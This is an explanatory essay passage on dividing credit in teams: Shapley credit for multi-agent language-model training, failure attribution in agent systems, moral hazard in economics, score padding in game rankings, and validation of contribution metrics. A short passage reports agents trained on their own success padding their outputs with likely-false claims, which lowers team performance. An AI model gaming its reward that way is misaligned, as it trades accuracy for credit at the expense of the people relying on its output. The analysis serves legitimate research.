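| Agent | Claims | Own success | Team reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | True findings 1 and 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Bob | True finding 1 and one false claim | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
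| Mary | Three false claims | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |
| **Total** | | **0.500** | **0.750** | **0.250** |

Alice and Bob reported the same finding, Mary made only false claims, and the team scored 0.250. Rewarding each agent for its own success gives Alice and Bob full credit each for the shared finding. Team reward gives Mary as much credit as Alice. The Shapley value splits credit for the finding between Alice and Bob and penalizes each agent for its own false claims.

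He and colleagues used a different score in their main training experiment, called F1. It combines *precision*, the share of the team's claims that are true, with *recall*, the share of the contradictions that the team finds. They trained a model with four billion parameters in teams of four. The Shapley version also included some team reward, and passed part of each agent's share to teammates whose messages that agent had cited. The results on new documentation, in percent, were:

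| Training reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3 | 6.2 | 10.5 |
| Own success | 12.2 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Team reward | 15.3 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 9.2 | 15.9 |

An agent trained on its own success more than doubled its F1 when working alone, but teams of such agents did worse than untrained teams. He et al. explain this with a calculation. If a list of r claims includes h true ones and there are t contradictions to find, F1 is 2h / (r + t). Adding a claim with probability q of being true raises the expected F1 only if q is greater than F1/2. Suppose an agent's own F1 is 4% and the team's is 16%. The agent gains from reporting any claim with more than a 2% chance of being true, but the team gains only if the chance is above 8%.

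Shapley credit mainly improved precision. In teams of eight, precision rose from 33.9% to 49.7%, but F1 rose only from 19.5% to 20.1%. Even after training, a team of four found only about two of the 20 contradictions in each collection.

Using the combined list as the value function also has drawbacks. An agent who confirms a teammate's finding adds nothing to the list but gets half the credit for it. And v(S) treats each agent's claims as fixed, even if Bob found a contradiction only because Alice told him where to look. Citation payments were meant to reward such help, but in a related experiment, Shapley credit worked about as well without them.

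A team can learn to cooperate without dividing the final score among its agents if a program can check individual messages. In another experiment, He and colleagues gave each agent only some of the facts needed for a decision. They trained the agents on messages that passed a check, mainly opening messages in which an agent had shared all its private facts. After training, the team's accuracy with divided facts rose by 17.7 points on problems that the agents could solve alone when given all the facts. A single agent with all the facts did no better after training (92.6%) than before (92.7%), so the team improved because the agents had become more useful to one another.

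### Reading credit from one transcript

Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns by calculating credit from a single transcript. A language model traces each scored part of the final answer back to the earlier statements it depends on. The method then finds the smallest sets of agents whose statements are enough to support that part, and calculates Shapley values from them.

Suppose Alice supplies a piece of evidence, Mary rewrites it, and Bob reaches the correct conclusion from Alice's original wording. Since Alice and Bob are sufficient to reach the conclusion, the method discards the longer route through all three. Alice and Bob each get half the credit, and Mary gets none. If Bob had needed Mary's version, each of the three would have got a third.

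In a team of three agents answering medical questions, the method needed 85.7% fewer calls to the language model than a full Shapley calculation, as one would expect from analysing one run instead of all seven non-empty groups of agents. The two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.814.

The result depends on the language model's judgement of which statement supports which, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that there is a single correct answer. A transcript also can't show what the agents would have written otherwise. If Mary knew the same evidence but kept quiet because Alice had already stated it, Alice would still get the credit. That makes sense as an explanation of the run, but it would overstate how much the team would lose without Alice. Jiang and colleagues also found the opposite problem. An agent that contributes little to the content can still do great damage if it fails.

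### Finding who caused a failure

Developers often look at these records because something has gone wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, provided that later steps were adjusted to fit. If a run contains several, the blame goes to the agent that made the earliest one. Suppose one agent misreads the question and a second agent later approves its answer without checking it. Correcting either mistake would have saved the run, but the first agent gets all the blame because its mistake came first.

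The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. The best language-model method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

These figures are out of date. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents EMFA, a method that traces how an error spreads from message to message. It identified the step more accurately than the 2025 methods in both parts of the dataset, although identifying the step was still much harder than identifying the agent.

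Diagnosis is easier when a developer monitors one system for a long time, because the same failures recur. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that incorrect code caused 48% of the failures in one programming team. Their method, which matches new runs with past failures, diagnosed failures in three systems with F1 scores of 63% to 79%. These scores are not directly comparable with the Who&When percentages, which come from many different teams and use a different measure.

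Newer datasets rely less on experts' judgement. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 runs that originally succeeded but failed after an error was inserted. Aegis-Bench has 9,533 failed runs with 24,843 inserted errors, according to *Who Broke the System?* (2026). Knowing where the error was inserted makes the labels more reliable, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make themselves. *DeFA* (2026) also notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer as to what caused them.

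*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses no labels and instead tests whether a diagnosis leads to a repair. It restores the failed run to the moment before the suspected step, carries out a proposed replacement and lets the same agent continue several times. It also repeats the original action as a control, because a second attempt may succeed by luck. If the run succeeds 50% of the time with the replacement and 40% with the original action, the replacement raises the success rate by only 10 percentage points.

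Like C3, this test depends on restoring the run correctly. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines which restored runs are accurate enough to analyse, given randomness and hidden state. A successful repair also does not prove that the replaced step caused the failure. For example, replacing Bob's final check with one that catches Mary's early mistake saves the run.

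## What do players do once they are rewarded by the measure?

Once a score decides rank, treasure or pay, players start to aim for it, and a measure that described old fights accurately can make new ones worse. Suppose Mary can either strengthen Bob's blow or attack for 5 points herself. The team deals 121 points if she helps and 115 if she attacks. The damage meter lists 0 under her name if she helps and 5 if she attacks. Both entries are accurate, but a guild that divided treasure by damage would give her a larger share for attacking, which lowers the team's total by 6 points.

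### Why joint work is hard to pay for

Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, imagine two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the weight they load in a day how much either man contributed, because it isn't the sum of two separate outputs. Each man can therefore ease off and let the other bear part of the loss. Alchian and Demsetz propose a supervisor who watches the workers and keeps whatever is left after paying them, which gives the supervisor a reason not to ease off too.

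In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) proved that no way of dividing the output between the two players solves the problem. Suppose Bob and Mary's output is the sum of their efforts, and that effort e costs each of them e²/2. The surplus is output minus both costs. An extra unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs about e, so the surplus is highest when each chooses an effort of 1. Output is then 2, the costs sum to 1, and the surplus is 1.

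If the two players split the output equally, each keeps only half of what extra effort adds, so each stops at an effort of 0.5. Output falls to 1, the costs to 0.25 and the surplus to 0.75. Unequal shares lower the surplus slightly. With a 60:40 split, the efforts are 0.6 and 0.4 and the surplus is 0.74.

More complicated rules fail too. The proof in Border (2004), *Moral hazard in teams*, works like this in the example:

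1. Both players are at the best effort, 1, and Bob considers cutting his to 0.9. This would save him 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095 and reduce output from 2 to 1.9.
2. To deter him, the rule must lower his pay by at least 0.095 when output is 1.9.
3. Output would also be 1.9 if Mary had cut her effort. The rule depends only on output, so it must lower her pay by at least 0.095 as well.
4. Together they must lose at least 0.19. But a rule that always hands out exactly what the team produced can take away only the missing 0.1.

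The theorem no longer holds if the players may throw output away. They could agree to take 1 each if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. A player who cut effort would save at most 0.5 and lose 1. Raids come close to this rule, because a group that almost kills a monster gets none of its treasure. In other settings the threat to discard output is hard to believe. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that players who had produced 1.9 would rather share it than discard it. They could promise the output to an outsider, but the outsider would then gain if they failed. The agreement also allows a second stable outcome, in which neither player makes any effort because neither can profitably reach 2 alone.

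Rasmusen also showed that the theorem depends on players not minding risk. If they dislike it enough, the team can threaten a lottery whenever output falls short, in which one member takes everything and the others pay fines.

### Paying marginal contributions

Paying players their marginal contributions restores full effort, because each player then keeps everything their extra effort adds. In the example, the payments total 2, which is the whole output. However, somebody has to know how much each player did.

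The total reward can exceed the output when the players' efforts strengthen each other, for the same reason that the marginal contributions to Bob's 121-point blow summed to 143. Suppose output is e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂/2. The best effort is now 2 each, which produces 6. If either player left, the other's effort would produce only 2, so each has a marginal contribution of 4. The rewards would total 8, which is 2 more than the team produced. A guild dividing treasure could not give out this much, but a website that awards points could, because it can create as many points as it likes.

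Sometimes a team can get efficient effort from its players with only a little more information than its total output. *How to share it out* describes a rule that does this while sharing out all the output, if pay can also depend on a ranking of the partners' efforts. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition for teams that record several kinds of output separately. It implies that two kinds are generally enough for three or more players who each choose one level of effort. Slacking by different players can then change the totals in different ways, so a rule doesn't have to punish everyone for every shortfall.

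### Paying for recorded output

If a log records what each player produced, paying each player for their own output solves the original example. Bob and Mary each choose an effort of 1, and their pay adds up to the output of 2. This works only because neither can help the other.

Suppose each can also put effort h into helping, at a cost of h²/2. Each unit of help adds 1 to the team's output, but the log lists it under the other player's name:

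| Pay | Own effort, each | Help, each | Team output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Best possible | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Equal shares are now better than rewarding recorded output, but this depends on team size. With four players, each able to help one teammate, equal shares give a surplus of 1.75 and rewarding recorded output gives 2. Mixing the two as OpenAI Five did, with a team spirit of 0.4, gives 2.2.

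In this example, helping doesn't make a player's own work harder. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) explains that when two tasks compete for the same time, rewarding the measured one draws effort away from the other. If the neglected task is essential and nobody can measure it, it may be best to reward neither, provided people will do some work without a reward.

Holmström also considers activities that raise the measure without producing anything. Suppose a player can do useful work or pad the score, each unit of either adds 1 to the score, and each activity again costs half the square of the effort. If pay equals the score, the player puts an effort of 1 into each. The useful output is 1 and the costs total 1, so the surplus is 0. If pay is half the score, the player puts 1/2 into each, and the surplus is 0.25. The weaker reward is better because it encourages less padding.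 Holmström gives the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, which gave managers strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers. Some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge, and the bank had to pay $185 million in penalties.

### Padding in game rankings

Players of online games also use the word *padding* for inflating a score. In *Final Fantasy XIV*, players could pad their scores by collecting a Dancer's single-target buffs until FF Logs changed its measures. Under rDPS, receiving a buff adds nothing to a player's score, and the player who gives it gains most by choosing whoever will use it best, which is also what the party needs.

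Warcraft Logs had a similar problem with Power Infusion, a priest's spell that makes an ally act faster. In February 2021 the site began marking ranked players who had received it, and soon showed how many such buffs each had received, according to Wowhead's *Warcraft Logs Rankings Page Now Marks Players Receiving Power Infusion*. Warcraft Logs' *External Caps in Season 4* describes a limit the site later tested on Power Infusion and three other buffs. A player may not receive more of a buff than one partner could have given. Two priests may both cast Power Infusion on the same player, for example if one dies during the fight, but the limit applies to their combined total. A result above the limit is removed from the rankings, but the player's teammates and guild keep their rankings.

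The cap doesn't require an estimate of how much damage the extra speed produced, which would be very hard to make. But a player with one helpful priest still has an advantage over a player with none, and the priest gets no credit. The rule also let a malicious teammate disqualify someone by giving them too many buffs, so Warcraft Logs added safeguards. In *Externals in Dragonflight Season 1* (2022), the site judged that the test had worked well and kept a cap for the next season, though it published no figures on how players' behaviour had changed.

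Other rules limit different ways of padding a score. A warlock can use Life Tap to turn health into magical energy, which gives healers more damage to heal. Warcraft Logs' *Dragon Soul Parsing Rules* disqualify a kill if players overuse Life Tap to raise healing scores. Large groups of weak enemies offer easy damage, so Warcraft Logs' *Ulduar Boss Parsing Rules* count at most 1 million points of damage per player against one such group and none against several others. Under these damage limits, a player who deals with the extra enemies loses rank even when the group needs someone to do it.

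### Rating players on wins alone

One way to prevent padding is to ignore recorded actions. ET: Legacy's *Bayesian Skill Rating*, the documentation for a free version of the team shooting game *Wolfenstein: Enemy Territory*, argues for this by comparing a medic who kills 20 easy targets with a player who avoids fights and captures the objective that wins the map. A rating based on kills would favour the medic, and players would learn to hunt easy targets. ET: Legacy therefore adapts TrueSkill, which uses only wins and losses, so that the way to raise a rating is to help the team win.

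This is a strong argument, and the theorem about dividing output doesn't weaken it, because rating points are not a fixed prize. Every member of the winning team can gain points without reducing a teammate's gain. The remaining loopholes concern who plays with whom. For example, a player could join the winning side just before the end, so ET: Legacy accounts for the time each player spends on each side.

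The main drawback of judging players by wins is that it takes many games. ET: Legacy reports that TrueSkill needs about 91 games per player to identify skill when teams have eight members. Suppose a passenger, someone who contributes little, lowers the team's chance of winning from 50% to 45%. After ten games, the passenger has about an even chance of having won at least half. Over 91 games, the passenger would win about 41 on average instead of 45.5, but luck alone typically changes the number by about 5. Adjusting for the other players' skill makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove this luck.

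Players also can't learn from a win-based rating which of their actions helped, so it suits matchmaking over a long season better than coaching or dividing the reward for one evening's play. Recorded actions give faster feedback, but only if players are not using them to gain rank.

### Pay and helping in experiments

Logs and rankings rarely show how much help players withheld. Dutcher, Oexl and colleagues (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams?*, measured it in a laboratory with 66 teams of four. In each round, participants chose how much effort to put into their own output and how much to help or sabotage each teammate. At first, each member received a quarter of the team's output. The researchers then added a bonus for one member, whose chance of winning it equalled their share of the team's output. In teams of four high-ability players, the averages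 were:

| Bonus | Own effort | Help to each teammate | Team output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 14.4 | 605 |
| 100 | 39.1 | 7.1 | 483 |
| 500 | 63.4 | 2.4 | 578 |

The smaller bonus halved helping and reduced output by a fifth. The larger one raised effort a great deal, but output did not differ significantly from its level without a bonus. In teams of four low-ability players, the larger bonus led to more sabotage than help.

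Every team played without a bonus first, so helping may have fallen partly because cooperation often declines when people repeat such games. Equal shares also worked better than theory predicts. The high-ability players' effort of 35.5 was well above the 19.5 that purely selfish players would choose, but far below the 78 that would have been best for the team.

Evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion less directly. Dutcher and colleagues cite Hamilton and colleagues' (2003) study of a garment factory, which suggests that able workers helped weaker ones after the factory switched from individual to team pay. *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks* reports that bonuses improved teams' performance in field experiments with more than 5,000 participants. This result supports rewarding teams but doesn't show how individual bonuses would have compared.

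Competition can also increase cooperation. Deversi and Spantig (2026), in *Incentive and Signaling Effects of Bonus Payments*, had 401 employees of a software company play a game in groups of three. Each had €10 to keep or put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. A bonus of €3 for the largest contributor raised contributions by 24% when managers had no information about earlier cooperation. This bonus rewarded cooperation itself, unlike the one in Dutcher and colleagues' study, which rewarded individual output. But the game recorded every contribution exactly, which is rarely possible with help at work.

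Castro, Ho and Mickeler (2026), in *Making Help Visible*, tried to reward real help in 78 branches of a Ugandan bank. About 60% of a banker's salary depended on individual results. In about half of the branches, chosen at random, the most supportive fifth of employees received a public award. Colleagues' votes made up two thirds of the score and supervisors' ratings the rest. Two months later, the researchers invited all the bankers to write advice for struggling colleagues and varied who would supposedly learn that they had done so:

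| Who would know | Agreed, no award in branch | Agreed, award in branch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 43% | 44% |
| Colleagues | 44% | 51% |
| Senior management | 43% | 56% |

Overall, the award raised the share of people who agreed to a ten-minute helping task by 8.9 percentage points, from 42.8%. It had almost no effect when the help was private, so it seems to have worked through reputation and career prospects rather than by making people more generous. Agreeing to such a short task is only a rough sign of everyday helpfulness, but junior bankers' monthly loans also nearly doubled, and the output of award winners and top performers did not fall.

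In branches without the award, bankers whom more colleagues had named as helpful were more likely to volunteer, but supervisors' ratings did not predict who would.

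## How can a measure of contribution be checked?

The researchers at the Ugandan bank could test the supervisors' ratings because they gave the bankers a chance to help and counted who took it. Analysts can rarely check a measure of contribution against anything so definite, because contribution depends on something nobody saw, such as how the game would have gone without Mary. Part of how credit is divided is also a convention, and that part would have no true answer even if we knew how every alternative would have gone.

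Bob's 121-point blow involves claims of both kinds:

| Claim | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Without Alice, Bob and Mary would deal 110 points | Factual | Running the fight without Alice |
| Ten of the points need both Bob and Mary | Factual | Running it with each alone and with both |
| Mary deserves half of those ten points | Convention | No observation |

A convention can still suit its purpose well or badly. In the divided kitchen, the two agents learned to cook far better with equal shares, but that isn't evidence that each agent produced half of the soup.

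To test the factual part, an analyst must specify the alternative exactly. *The Counterfactual Combine* (2026) does this for repeated tasks such as field-goal kicks in American football. It compares a player's success rate with the rate that would have resulted if the same attempts had gone to other players at random, in proportions the analyst chooses beforehand. If a kicker makes 80% of his attempts and the others would have made 85% of them, his rate is 5 percentage points below this baseline.

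### Expert opinion and market price

The weakest test is whether a measure agrees with what people already believe. Pappalardo, Cintia and colleagues (2017), in *Human Perception of Performance*, studied the marks that three Italian sports newspapers gave players in 760 matches of Serie A, Italy's top soccer league. Any two newspapers' marks had a correlation of 0.76, which suggests the reporters could recognise a good performance.

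The researchers then trained a program to predict the marks. When it used 150 statistics about each player's own actions, its predictions correlated with the real marks at about 0.55. Adding context, such as the result of the match and what bookmakers had expected, raised the correlation to 0.68. The most informative statistics were saves for goalkeepers and goals for forwards, but for defenders and midfielders they were mainly about the whole team, such as its goal difference. Reporters who all give defenders higher marks after a win will agree with one another even if none of them has judged the defending. A measure of defending that matches their marks may also just reflect results.

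Market prices have a similar weakness as a benchmark, since DEFCON's agreement with them may partly reflect the strength of defenders' teams. Tuning a measure to fit such a benchmark could build the benchmark's biases into the measure, so Bischofberger and colleagues set the five-metre distance in their method by hand.

A measure that captures help missing from the score sheet should sometimes disagree with reporters, who can easily overlook the same help. Such disagreement is most useful as a reason to check for errors, as with Karl Malone's surprisingly low rating in Jacobs's data.

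### Discrimination, stability and independence

An analyst can also check whether a measure gives consistent results. Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analytics*, propose three *meta-metrics*, or statistics about statistics:

- *Discrimination* is the share of the variance between players in one season that is not due to chance.
- *Stability* is the share of the variance, after removing chance, that comes from lasting differences between players rather than from changes between seasons.
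- *Independence* is the share of a metric's variance that other metrics cannot predict.

Suppose the league average stays constant and the variance of a rating has three parts: 6 from lasting differences between players, 2 from changes in a player's form or teammates between seasons, and 8 from chance. Discrimination is (6 + 2) / (6 + 2 + 8) = 0.50, and stability is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. If other statistics account for 60% of the rating's variance, its independence is 0.40.

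Franks and colleagues estimated how much of the difference between players was due to chance by repeatedly drawing random samples of each team's games and recalculating the players' season figures. Among 70 basketball statistics, three-point percentage did worst on both discrimination and stability. More than half of the differences between players' three-point percentages in a season were due to chance. Steals had an independence of about 0.40, among the highest, so they contained information that the other 69 statistics missed.

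None of the three shows that a metric measures contribution. Franks and colleagues point out that the zip code of a player's birthplace would score perfectly on all of them. An ordinary damage meter has a milder version of this problem. It credits Mary with almost no damage in every fight, so her figure is very stable, but it always omits her enabled output.

Choosing measures for their stability can remove relevant information. Bischofberger and colleagues tested their defensive scores partly by correlating scores from the two halves of a season. Scores that ignored the danger of each pass were generally more consistent, but the score that agreed best with outside ratings included it.

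Mary's contribution really does change when her allies change, so instability in a measure is not always a fault. Franks and colleagues argue that whether such variation counts as noise depends on the decision the measure is meant to inform. An end-of-season award can include the effects of luck and good teammates because they are part of what happened, but a club that wants to sign the player needs to remove those effects.

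### Good predictions with the wrong credit

Predicting games that played no part in the fitting is a harder test, because a rating that mostly reflects past luck will fail it. It is tempting to conclude that a measure that passes must also divide credit correctly, but the inseparable pair is a counterexample. If Bob and Mary always play together and are worth 10 points more than two average players, several explanations fit every game. They differ only in what would happen if an average player replaced one of them:

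| Source of the 10 points | Both play | Bob without Mary | Mary without Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Half from each | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Mary | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Only the two together | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Only games with Bob or Mary missing could distinguish these cases. If the last case were true, how to divide the 10 points between them would still be a matter of convention.

The problem remains when two players, Bob and Mary, are occasionally apart. Suppose exactly one of them is on court for 4 of a game's 100 possessions. Moving 5 points of credit per 100 possessions from Bob to Mary then changes the predicted margin by at most 0.2 points. The best model that Watts and colleagues tested had a typical error of almost 13 points, so a serious mistake in dividing credit between Bob and Mary would hardly affect its measured accuracy.

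Checks on whole teams have the same limitation. Jacobs compares each team's actual margin with the average of its players' ratings, weighted by possessions. Two teammates with equal playing time could exchange any amount of credit without changing that average.

### Prediction after players change teams

Paine (2009) pointed out in *Team Continuity, Part I* that ratings from one season can predict the next season's results accurately just because most teams keep their stars. In FanSided's *What's the best advanced stat?* (2019), the analyst Ben Taylor therefore grouped basketball teams by how much of their core line-up had returned. He predicted each team's margin from its players' ratings in the previous season and the minutes they went on to play, then compared it with the actual margin.

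One of the measures was the Player Efficiency Rating (PER), which depends heavily on how much a player scores. PER typically predicted a team's next-season margin to within 3 points per game when the team's core stayed together, but when the core changed a lot, it did worse than a deliberately crude measure based only on minutes played and the team's results. Players' PERs changed little from year to year, even when they changed teams, but the measure seems to have credited the wrong players.

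The ranking of the measures also depended on which teams they had to predict. Adjusted plus-minus was the most accurate for 41 strong teams that kept nearly all of their core, with a typical error of 2.4 points. A model based on recorded events did best for teams whose core had changed. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* therefore argues that the test should match the intended use. For recruitment, this means fitting a rating only to information from before a player moves and checking it against their contribution afterwards.

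If a measure's prediction fails after a player changes teams, the measure is not necessarily wrong, because the player's real contribution may have changed with the new teammates. Ghimire, Ehrlich and Sanders (2020), in *Measuring individual worker output in a complementary team setting*, examined Real Plus-Minus, a published form of adjusted plus-minus, over six NBA seasons. When they compared each player's seasons with one another, the player's rating rose by 0.17 points for each one-point rise in the average rating of teammates. A second method gave 0.66, but it did not hold the player's own ability constant. Good players tend to share the court with other good players, which could explain part of the larger figure.

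Ghimire and colleagues conclude that players contribute more alongside better teammates. However, the same pattern would appear if the rating credited players with some of their teammates' contributions. Ordinary league data make it hard to separate these explanations because, as Ghimire and colleagues note, leagues do not pair players at random.

### Assigning people to teams at random

Experimenters can pair people at random. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, did so as follows:

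1. Participants took tests of memory, pattern recognition and optimisation alone.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups of three, each with one person from the top, middle and bottom third of individual scores. The groups then solved similar problems together.
3. The researchers predicted each group's result from its members' individual scores and subtracted the prediction from the actual result.
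4. They repeated this with new groups, up to four per person, and averaged the differences for each person.

If Mary's four groups beat their predictions by 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 standard deviations, her score is the average, 0.125. A single assignment would not be enough, because one group's success could be due to any of its members or to how well they happened to get on. Random assignment also prevents the best team members from choosing one another.

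The final sample had 255 people in 343 groups. A person one standard deviation better as a "team player" raised a group's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of individual skill at the task. This ability was almost uncorrelated with IQ (0.045) and weakly correlated (0.156) with scores on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

The memory task came close to isolating enabled output. In most groups, each member memorised different material. People's scores on their own material were 0.09 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in their teammates' average score on the emotion test. The teammates had never seen that material, so they could not have supplied the answers. Weidmann and Deming suggest that the teammates encouraged more effort. A record of who memorised what would credit the improvement to the person who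 memorised the material instead of to their teammates.

The evidence that the ability carries over to new tasks is weaker. Eighty-five groups also solved a code-breaking problem that the researchers had not used to calculate the scores. Groups whose average team-player score was one standard deviation higher did 0.145 standard deviations better, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.185). Weidmann and Deming overstate this result when they say it validates the effect. Four groups per person are also too few to measure anyone precisely, so the study is better evidence that people differ in this ability than of who the best team players are.

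Even a much larger experiment of this kind would estimate only Mary's average effect across random teammates. It wouldn't show how well she works with Bob, or divide one group's result among its members. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) adapted the design to another role in *How Do You Find A Good Manager?*, measuring managers by repeatedly assigning them to different teams.

### Simulations with a known answer

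In a simulation, an analyst can run the same situation with and without a player. Chen and colleagues tested C3's credits for language-model agents this way, running each message many more times. An analyst can also choose the true effects, generate results from them and see whether a measure recovers them. For example, in fights that all include Bob, this would show that the regression gives Mary 10.5 points, although her true effect is 10 without Alice and 11 with her.

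A simulation of people is only as good as its model of how they behave. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested whether AI agents could stand in for human team members by having people lead teams of each. According to NBER's *Leadership Skills*, each leader worked with six randomly assigned human teams on a problem whose essential information was split among the members. Leaders' results with AI agents correlated at 0.81 with their effect on human teams.

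This is good evidence that AI agents can stand in for human followers in ranking leaders on such a task. But a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variance unexplained, and it doesn't show that a leader's effect is the same size with AI followers as with human ones.

Even a perfect simulation of Bob's fight would provide only the eight values of v(S), one for each subset of the players. Those values are equally consistent with Mary's 5.33 points under the Shapley value and her 10.5 under FF Logs' method, so the simulation couldn't show which score is right.
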